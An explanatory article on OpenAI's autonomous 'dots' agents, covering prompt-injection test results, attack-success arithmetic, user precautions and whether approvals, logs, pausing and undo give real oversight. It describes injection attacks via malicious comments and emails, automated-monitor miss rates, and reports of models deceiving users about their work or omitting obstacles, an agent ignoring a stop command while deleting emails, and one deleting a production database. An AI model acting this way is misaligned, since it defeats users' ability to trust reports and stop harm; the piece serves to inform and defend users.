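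Attacks could still succeed occasionally, even though none did in these 100 runs. If the true success rate were 3%, OpenAI would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks in 100 runs. GPT-Red wrote all the attack emails, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train the model, so dots may be less prepared for an attacker who works differently.

Human testers impersonated coworkers and posed as marketplace websites or other automated agents. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and every attempt to make them send data from an OpenAI email address to a Gmail address failed. But in early tests, the testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI updated the rules and found that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

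OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities remaining. It said that successful attacks usually took a lot of preparation and either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques across several services, and that they were often hard to repeat. This is reassuring about crude mass emails, but less so for someone whose accounts are valuable enough to justify the effort.

These figures may no longer apply if dots have moved to a newer model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted them in response. Jailbreaks are attempts by users to get around a model's rules, so this finding doesn't measure prompt injection, but it shows that a newer model isn't always more robust.

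Results for comparable agents vary widely, and safeguards can make a large difference. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2026, 31.5% of attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them, according to VentureBeat. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used different attacks, so they don't show whether its agent is safer than a dot. The Gray Swan test is the closest to an outside measurement of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI took part in it and published the result.

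### A low rate over many attempts

A dot may face more than one attack, which would make the overall chance of a successful attack higher than the 0.21% rate for a single attack. If each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table uses the rate from OpenAI's GPT-Red test and a rate one-tenth as high.

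| Attacks the dot reads | If 0.21% succeed | If 0.021% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 19% | 2.1% |
| 365, or one a day for a year | 54% | 7.4% |

Few users are likely to receive a skilled attack every day, and most junk mail contains no instructions for an AI agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages apply to its test environments and don't give the probability of a real breach.

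Real attempts aren't independent, either. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten tries. Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200 tries without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some situations apparently resist repeated attacks, so a formula that assumes independence can overstate the risk. The success rate after 200 tries was still far higher than after one.

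The number of users also matters to an attacker. If 10,000 dots read the same malicious comment and it works on 0.21% of them, the attacker succeeds with 21 users, even if none of them is a particularly attractive target.

### Precautions

It isn't realistic to rely on users to spot an attack, and limits they set in advance are more dependable. In a blog post about Cowork that VentureBeat quoted, Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argued that it isn't fair to tell non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions. His objection applies even more to a dot that works while its user is asleep.

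The most useful precaution is to connect fewer accounts. If the agent in the dinner example could read only the calendar, the malicious comment couldn't lead it to a reset code in Gmail. A user who wants a dot to read their everyday email can have banks and other important services send reset codes to a separate address that the dot can't access. On its page for the older agent, OpenAI advised users to enable only the apps they needed for the current task and to either avoid logging in to sensitive accounts or log out afterwards.

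Website access should be narrow too. Keeping the cloud browser on "Always ask" lets the user refuse an unfamiliar site, but it can't protect them from a malicious comment on a site they have already allowed. They can also block sites the dot never needs and clear its cookies after a task. Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

Specific requests also help. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI says worked 50% of the time in testing. In that test, the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. A narrower request, such as "Summarise today's emails from Maria, and don't open any links", would give an attacker far fewer opportunities.

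People who handle especially sensitive information can consider Lockdown Mode, which personal users can turn on under Settings > Security. OpenAI says it limits or turns off features such as live web access and live app connections. It is unclear whether Lockdown Mode covers dots, and a dot would be much less useful without those features.

Users should keep passwords, security codes and payment details out of the conversation and any document the dot can read, because a hijacked dot could pass them on.

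## Whether these controls give the user real oversight

A dot can misjudge an ordinary request even when no attacker is involved, and its user then has to find and correct the mistake. A user has real oversight of an agent when they know what it is doing, understand it well enough to judge it, can intervene before harm is done, and do so when needed.

Settings can help with knowledge, understanding and the means to intervene, but the user still has to decide to intervene. In the example of the archived lease messages, the user could have opened the archive on any day of the month but never did, because their inbox was clean and they saw no reason to look.

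Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which discusses weapons and self-driving cars. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users and to the relevant facts of the situation. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own responsibility for the outcome.

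This test doesn't require anyone to approve each action. A dot that kept the sister's operation out of a message to her mother would be responding to the user's reasons, even if the user was asleep. Someone who taps "Allow" without understanding the request may lack meaningful control, even though they made the final decision. Tracing is difficult for a dot because the relevant knowledge is split between OpenAI's engineers, who understand the model, and the user, who knows the sister but may have only a vague idea of what the dot can do with her email.

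### What "always in control" would require

OpenAI's launch post for dots has a section called "You're always in control", which covers safeguards, permissions and approvals. In its safety post of the same day, OpenAI promised to help "keep important decisions in your hands". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* had already used the phrase "You're always in control" in July 2025, explaining that ChatGPT would request permission before consequential actions and that the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task at any point.

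Because a dot, unlike that agent, also starts work by itself, more has to be true before its user is always in control:

1. Nothing consequential happens without the user's permission.
2. The user understands what they are permitting.
3. The user can see what the dot has done.
4. The user can stop the dot or undo its work.

These premises can partly make up for one another. A user who reads an email carefully before approving it has little need to recall it once it is sent. Approving each change to a to-do list is similarly less necessary if the user can see and reverse them all. The user therefore controls an action only if they can give informed approval beforehand, or if they get prompt notice and can reverse it afterwards.

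### Consequential actions without permission

The claim that a dot acts with the user's permission is too easily true if "permission" includes standing settings, because some setting allowed almost everything the dot does. For instance, a user who tapped "Always allow" in October also gave permission for actions they won't see in December. It is more useful to know whether a dot asks before each consequential action.

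OpenAI came close to defining "consequential" for workplaces on June 8. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026), administrators can choose when ChatGPT asks members before it uses a connected app. The default setting, "Important actions", lets ChatGPT read automatically but makes it ask before an action that may have significant effects outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Stricter options include "Any changes" and "Always ask". The default predates dots and may not govern them, but it shows which actions OpenAI has considered serious enough to need approval.

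Users have the most real oversight over payments, because the dot can't skip ChatGPT Wallet's security check and has to leave money transfers to the user. If a shop accepts payment outside the wallet, the dot itself may have to recognise that it should ask the user, and in OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, its model didn't always do so.

Whether the dot asks before it messages other people depends on the settings the user has chosen.

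Reading generally fails the test. After the user makes the single decision to connect a mailbox, a dot may read hundreds of private messages in the background. Reading is often harmless, which is how OpenAI's workplace default treats it, but a detail from one message can later turn up in a web search or a draft to someone else.

No approval system can cover what a dot fails to do. Someone who lets a dot watch their bills may stop opening the bills themselves. If the dot then overlooks a final reminder from the water company, the user gets no approval request because the dot hasn't tried to do anything.

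### Whether people read what they approve

The best evidence on approval habits comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because a user who correctly rejected three unsafe commands out of 100 and approved the rest would also have a 97% approval rate. To find out whether people are paying attention, a researcher has to include a request they should refuse.

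Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the research company recorded the answer.

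Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI system checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
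| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added less than one percentage point to what the automated check caught alone. In practice, they might have added more, because people who see only a few requests may read them more carefully.

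The number of earlier requests seems to affect how often testers refused dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed level.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than most users, because the code wasn't theirs. But Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded these sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their work could explain part of the gap.

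### How approval changes with experience

Many users eventually stop answering requests one by one. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share passed 40% by about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber.

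Users show the same habit when they write standing rules. Anthropic found in June that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

Experienced users still supervise, though. In the February study, they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unsigned summary. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This may be the better method for a programmer at a screen. But a dot's user is often asleep or at work, so they could bring the habit of automatic approval to dots without the habit of watching.

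### How far the coding evidence applies to dots

The 13.6% figure is not an estimate of how often a dot's user would catch a mistake, and several differences should make it easier for that user to catch one. Coding agents present developers with dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often as terse commands. A dot is likely to ask less often, and its request may contain an email that anyone can understand. The user also cares more about their own money and relatives than the testers did about a practice project.

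Other differences make a dot's user more likely than the testers to miss a problem. The testers were already working on the task when the dangerous command appeared, whereas a dot's request may reach a user in a supermarket queue, hours after they last thought about the subject. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while the message about lunch with the mother looked kind and sensible unless the user remembered a promise.

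Fatigue may also build differently when requests are spread over days. The experiment measured requests within one session, but someone who answers five a day takes ten days to reach 50, and sleep may restore some of their attention. Even so, a user who has approved 50 good drafts has some reason to trust the next one, which makes it hard not to skim.

Anthropic reports that programmers using Claude Code rejected 39% of requests to approve a whole plan, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. This suggests that people engage more when they have something substantial to judge. The difference doesn't measure how well they spotted risks, because they may have rejected many plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

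A dot's user can apply this by asking for a plan before a large job. For the volunteer event, the dot could list every shift change and message it proposes. The organiser would notice that the plan moves the only first-aider to the morning, which they might miss in 12 separate requests.

### An agent's account of its own work

A user who didn't read a request carefully can still catch the mistake afterwards if they find out what happened. The easiest way to find out is to ask the dot, but its answer may not be enough, as two recent OpenAI models show.

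OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before it launched dots, partly because the model regularly deceived users about its work. The summary of Casey Newton's launch-day article says the model was scrapped, while TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) says it was delayed over safety concerns. OpenAI evidently looked for this problem and acted on what it found, but it can withhold a model only for faults its tests detect.

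OpenAI reported a milder version of the problem in November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. It is unclear whether dots use GPT-6.2 Astra or have similar instructions.

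An omission can mislead as much as a false statement. In the apartment search, a property site might block the cloud browser while the dot finds nothing on the others. "No new matches today" would then be accurate, but the user would conclude that nothing suitable had come up, even though the dot never checked a quarter of the listings.

### Records made by the system

A record made by the system depends less on the model's honesty or memory than the dot's own account does. When a dot sends an email, the model produces a request and ordinary software carries it out. That software can store the time, the recipient and whether the message went through, regardless of what the model later tells the user. The dot's account is text the model writes afterwards from whatever information it still has about the job. If the two disagree about whether a message went out, the record is more reliable.

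The user can check the dot's claims against the Activity view if its entries come directly from the software that carries out the dot's actions. If a model writes the entries as summaries, they may leave out the same things as the dot's report. Ortiz's description doesn't make clear which kind of entry the view uses, and some screens combine both, with a written summary above the raw details.

Even an accurate record can show that the dot opened a rental contract but not that it misread the notice period. A complete record of a busy week might also run to thousands of entries, and few users will read them all. ChatGPT's security history, which OpenAI introduced on September 25, records sign-ins and changes to security settings for the user's OpenAI account, but not what a dot did elsewhere.

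The most reliable evidence of what a dot did is often outside ChatGPT. The Sent folder shows which emails were sent, and the bank statement shows what the user paid. The dot doesn't write these records, although a dot with enough access could delete a sent message. Reading leaves much less evidence. An inbox normally doesn't show which old emails an agent opened through a connected app, so the user may have only OpenAI's record of what the agent read.

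Spot checks against outside records can find a frequent problem but easily miss a rare one. If 5% of the entries in a dot's reports were wrong, a user who checked five at random would have about a 23% chance of finding an error. Checking 20 would raise the chance to about 64%. It makes sense to check the most important entries first, such as whether the dot sent the lease renewal, instead of choosing at random.

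### Stopping an agent

Pausing a dot is a stronger control than typing "stop" in the conversation, because the model has to interpret a typed message and may misinterpret it or continue anyway.

In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, a blog post about his own AI assistant, Lambert (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails in February after its user, Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, told it to stop. Lambert blames designs in which "the control and the actor live in the same location". The model receives the user's instruction as text in the conversation, and software may remove that text when it shortens a long conversation to make room.

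He would fix this by putting the control in the software around the model. A pause button can work this way if the software stops carrying out the model's requests, whatever the model produces next. In an emergency, the user should press pause before trying to reason with the dot.

Some harm happens too fast for a user to stop it by pressing a button. Lambert also recounts an April case in which a company founder said that a coding agent had deleted the firm's production database and all its backups with a single request to a cloud provider. The headline of the news report he links to says this took nine seconds. The deletion was over before anyone could have noticed, so only a limit set beforehand or a backup the agent couldn't reach would have helped.

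A personal dot is unlikely to have access to a production database, but it can empty a folder or email 200 contacts nearly as quickly. Stopping the dot is most useful during long jobs with many small steps, where the user can still protect whatever it hasn't reached.

### Undoing what it has done

A user can undo an action only if they notice it and respond while it can still be reversed. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, checking the dot's purchases once a week is enough. An email may be cancellable for only a few seconds, so the user has to read it before the dot sends it.

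Reversing the change doesn't always reverse its effects. The user can quickly restore the letting agency's messages from the archive, but they have already lost the lease. A user who cancels their old broadband contract by mistake may get the connection back only at a higher price. When an action is described as "reversible", this often means that the data can be restored, but the user cares about the consequences of the action.

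Information is the hardest thing to take back. Once a dot has told the mother about the operation, deleting the message from the user's Sent folder doesn't undo the disclosure. A card number sent to a dishonest shop can't be taken back either, but the user can at least cancel the card, while the sister has no similar remedy.

She is also one of several people the user's controls don't help. A rental agent may hold a Saturday viewing for the user and turn somebody else away. A volunteer may arrange childcare around a shift that the dot then moves back. These people can't see the Activity view, pause the dot or decline a request. Even if the user corrects the mistake on Friday, the volunteer may already have paid the babysitter.

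Actions that affect other people need more care than their consequences for the user would suggest, because the user's approval shows only that the user accepts the risk.

### The case for asking less often

The evidence on approval habits supports asking for approval less often at least as well as it supports adding warnings, perhaps with a delay before the "Allow" button works. If people refuse only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, asking more often may make them less attentive to the requests that matter. A dot that asks before archiving each of 400 newsletters also saves its user little work.

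A standing rule can express what the user wants better than a hurried approval. A user might write the rule "Draft replies to my landlord, but never send them" after thinking about the landlord, then on a crowded train approve a reply because it looks polite. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition supports this view, since a dot that follows a well-considered rule responds to its user's reasons even when nobody is watching.

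But a rule covers only what the user anticipated, and circumstances change. For example, a rule that lets the dot accept every invitation from the user's sister may become a nuisance when she starts organising a wedding. Users need to reread their rules occasionally, but this is still much less work than approving every action.

Unlike human reviewers, automated checks don't get tired or bored. Anthropic was confident enough in its check to announce on October 22 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the check missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

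These results don't transfer directly to the check OpenAI runs before a dot acts. Any competent reviewer can see the danger in a command that deletes a database, but seeing the danger in a message about lunch requires knowing about the secret.

Protecting users is also different from giving them oversight. If OpenAI's check blocks a harmful email at 3 a.m., the user is safer, but OpenAI's system made the decision, using standards the user can't fully inspect. Many people would accept that arrangement, as they do with a spam filter. The check makes the dot a better product, but it doesn't make the statement "you're always in control" more accurate.

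People also delegate to human assistants without approving every letter. This works partly because the assistant can explain decisions, remembers corrections and could be fired for mistakes. A dot can explain some decisions and retain some corrections, though unreliably, and other people bear the consequences of its mistakes. Its user therefore has more reason to check its work than the employer of a trusted assistant does, even if the dot makes fewer errors.

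A practical compromise is to require approval only for actions that affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding and checks on several sessions as needed. When the agent reviews a colleague's proposed code change for him, he reads each action before it goes ahead. Similarly, a user could let a dot sort files and research prices freely but read every message before it is sent.

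### Where the claim holds

The table shows what the four premises imply for common actions if a mailbox is set to "Allow read actions", a to-do app is set to "Allow low-risk actions", and both levels work for dots as they do in the rest of ChatGPT.

| Action | Does the dot ask first? | Is the approval likely to be informed? | Can the user see it afterwards? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
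| Buying something through ChatGPT Wallet | Yes, every time | Usually, if they check the item and total | Yes, on the card statement | Often, by returning it |
| Transferring money | The user makes the transfer | Yes, if they check the recipient | Yes, at the bank | Often not |
| Emailing another person | Yes | Only if they read the draft | Yes, in the Sent folder | Rarely |
| Ticking off a to-do item | Probably not | There is no request to read | Probably, in the app | Usually, if they notice in time |
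| Reading private mail in the background | Only when the user connects the mailbox | Partly, since they can't know what will arrive | Perhaps, depending on the Activity view | No, though they can stop further reading |
| Overlooking something important | No | There is no request to read | Only by checking the original source | Only before the deadline |

OpenAI's claim is strongest for purchases through the wallet. The user has to approve each one, the request includes something concrete to check, and the bank keeps its own record. Money transfers are harder to reverse, but the user performs them and can check the recipient first. In both cases, the control doesn't depend on the dot's judgement of when to ask.

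Changes to a to-do list can also meet the standard without the user approving each one, because the user can see them in the app and reverse them. They no longer meet it when the dot makes more changes than anyone will look through, or when a deadline passes before the user notices a change.

For email, the user's habits matter more than any setting. Users who read each draft carefully control what goes out in their name, but those who approve drafts as quickly as the testers approved commands can only look back at their mistakes in the Sent folder, with few ways to correct them. If there are too many drafts to read, it is better to have the dot write to fewer people than to loosen the permission.

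The controls don't give the user real oversight of background reading or of things the dot overlooks. In both cases, the user doesn't get a useful question beforehand or a dependable way to fix the problem afterwards. Users can limit the reading by choosing which accounts to connect. For a lease, a tax bill or a medical appointment, they can keep their own reminder in a calendar that the dot can't change, so they don't miss the deadline if the dot misses a message.
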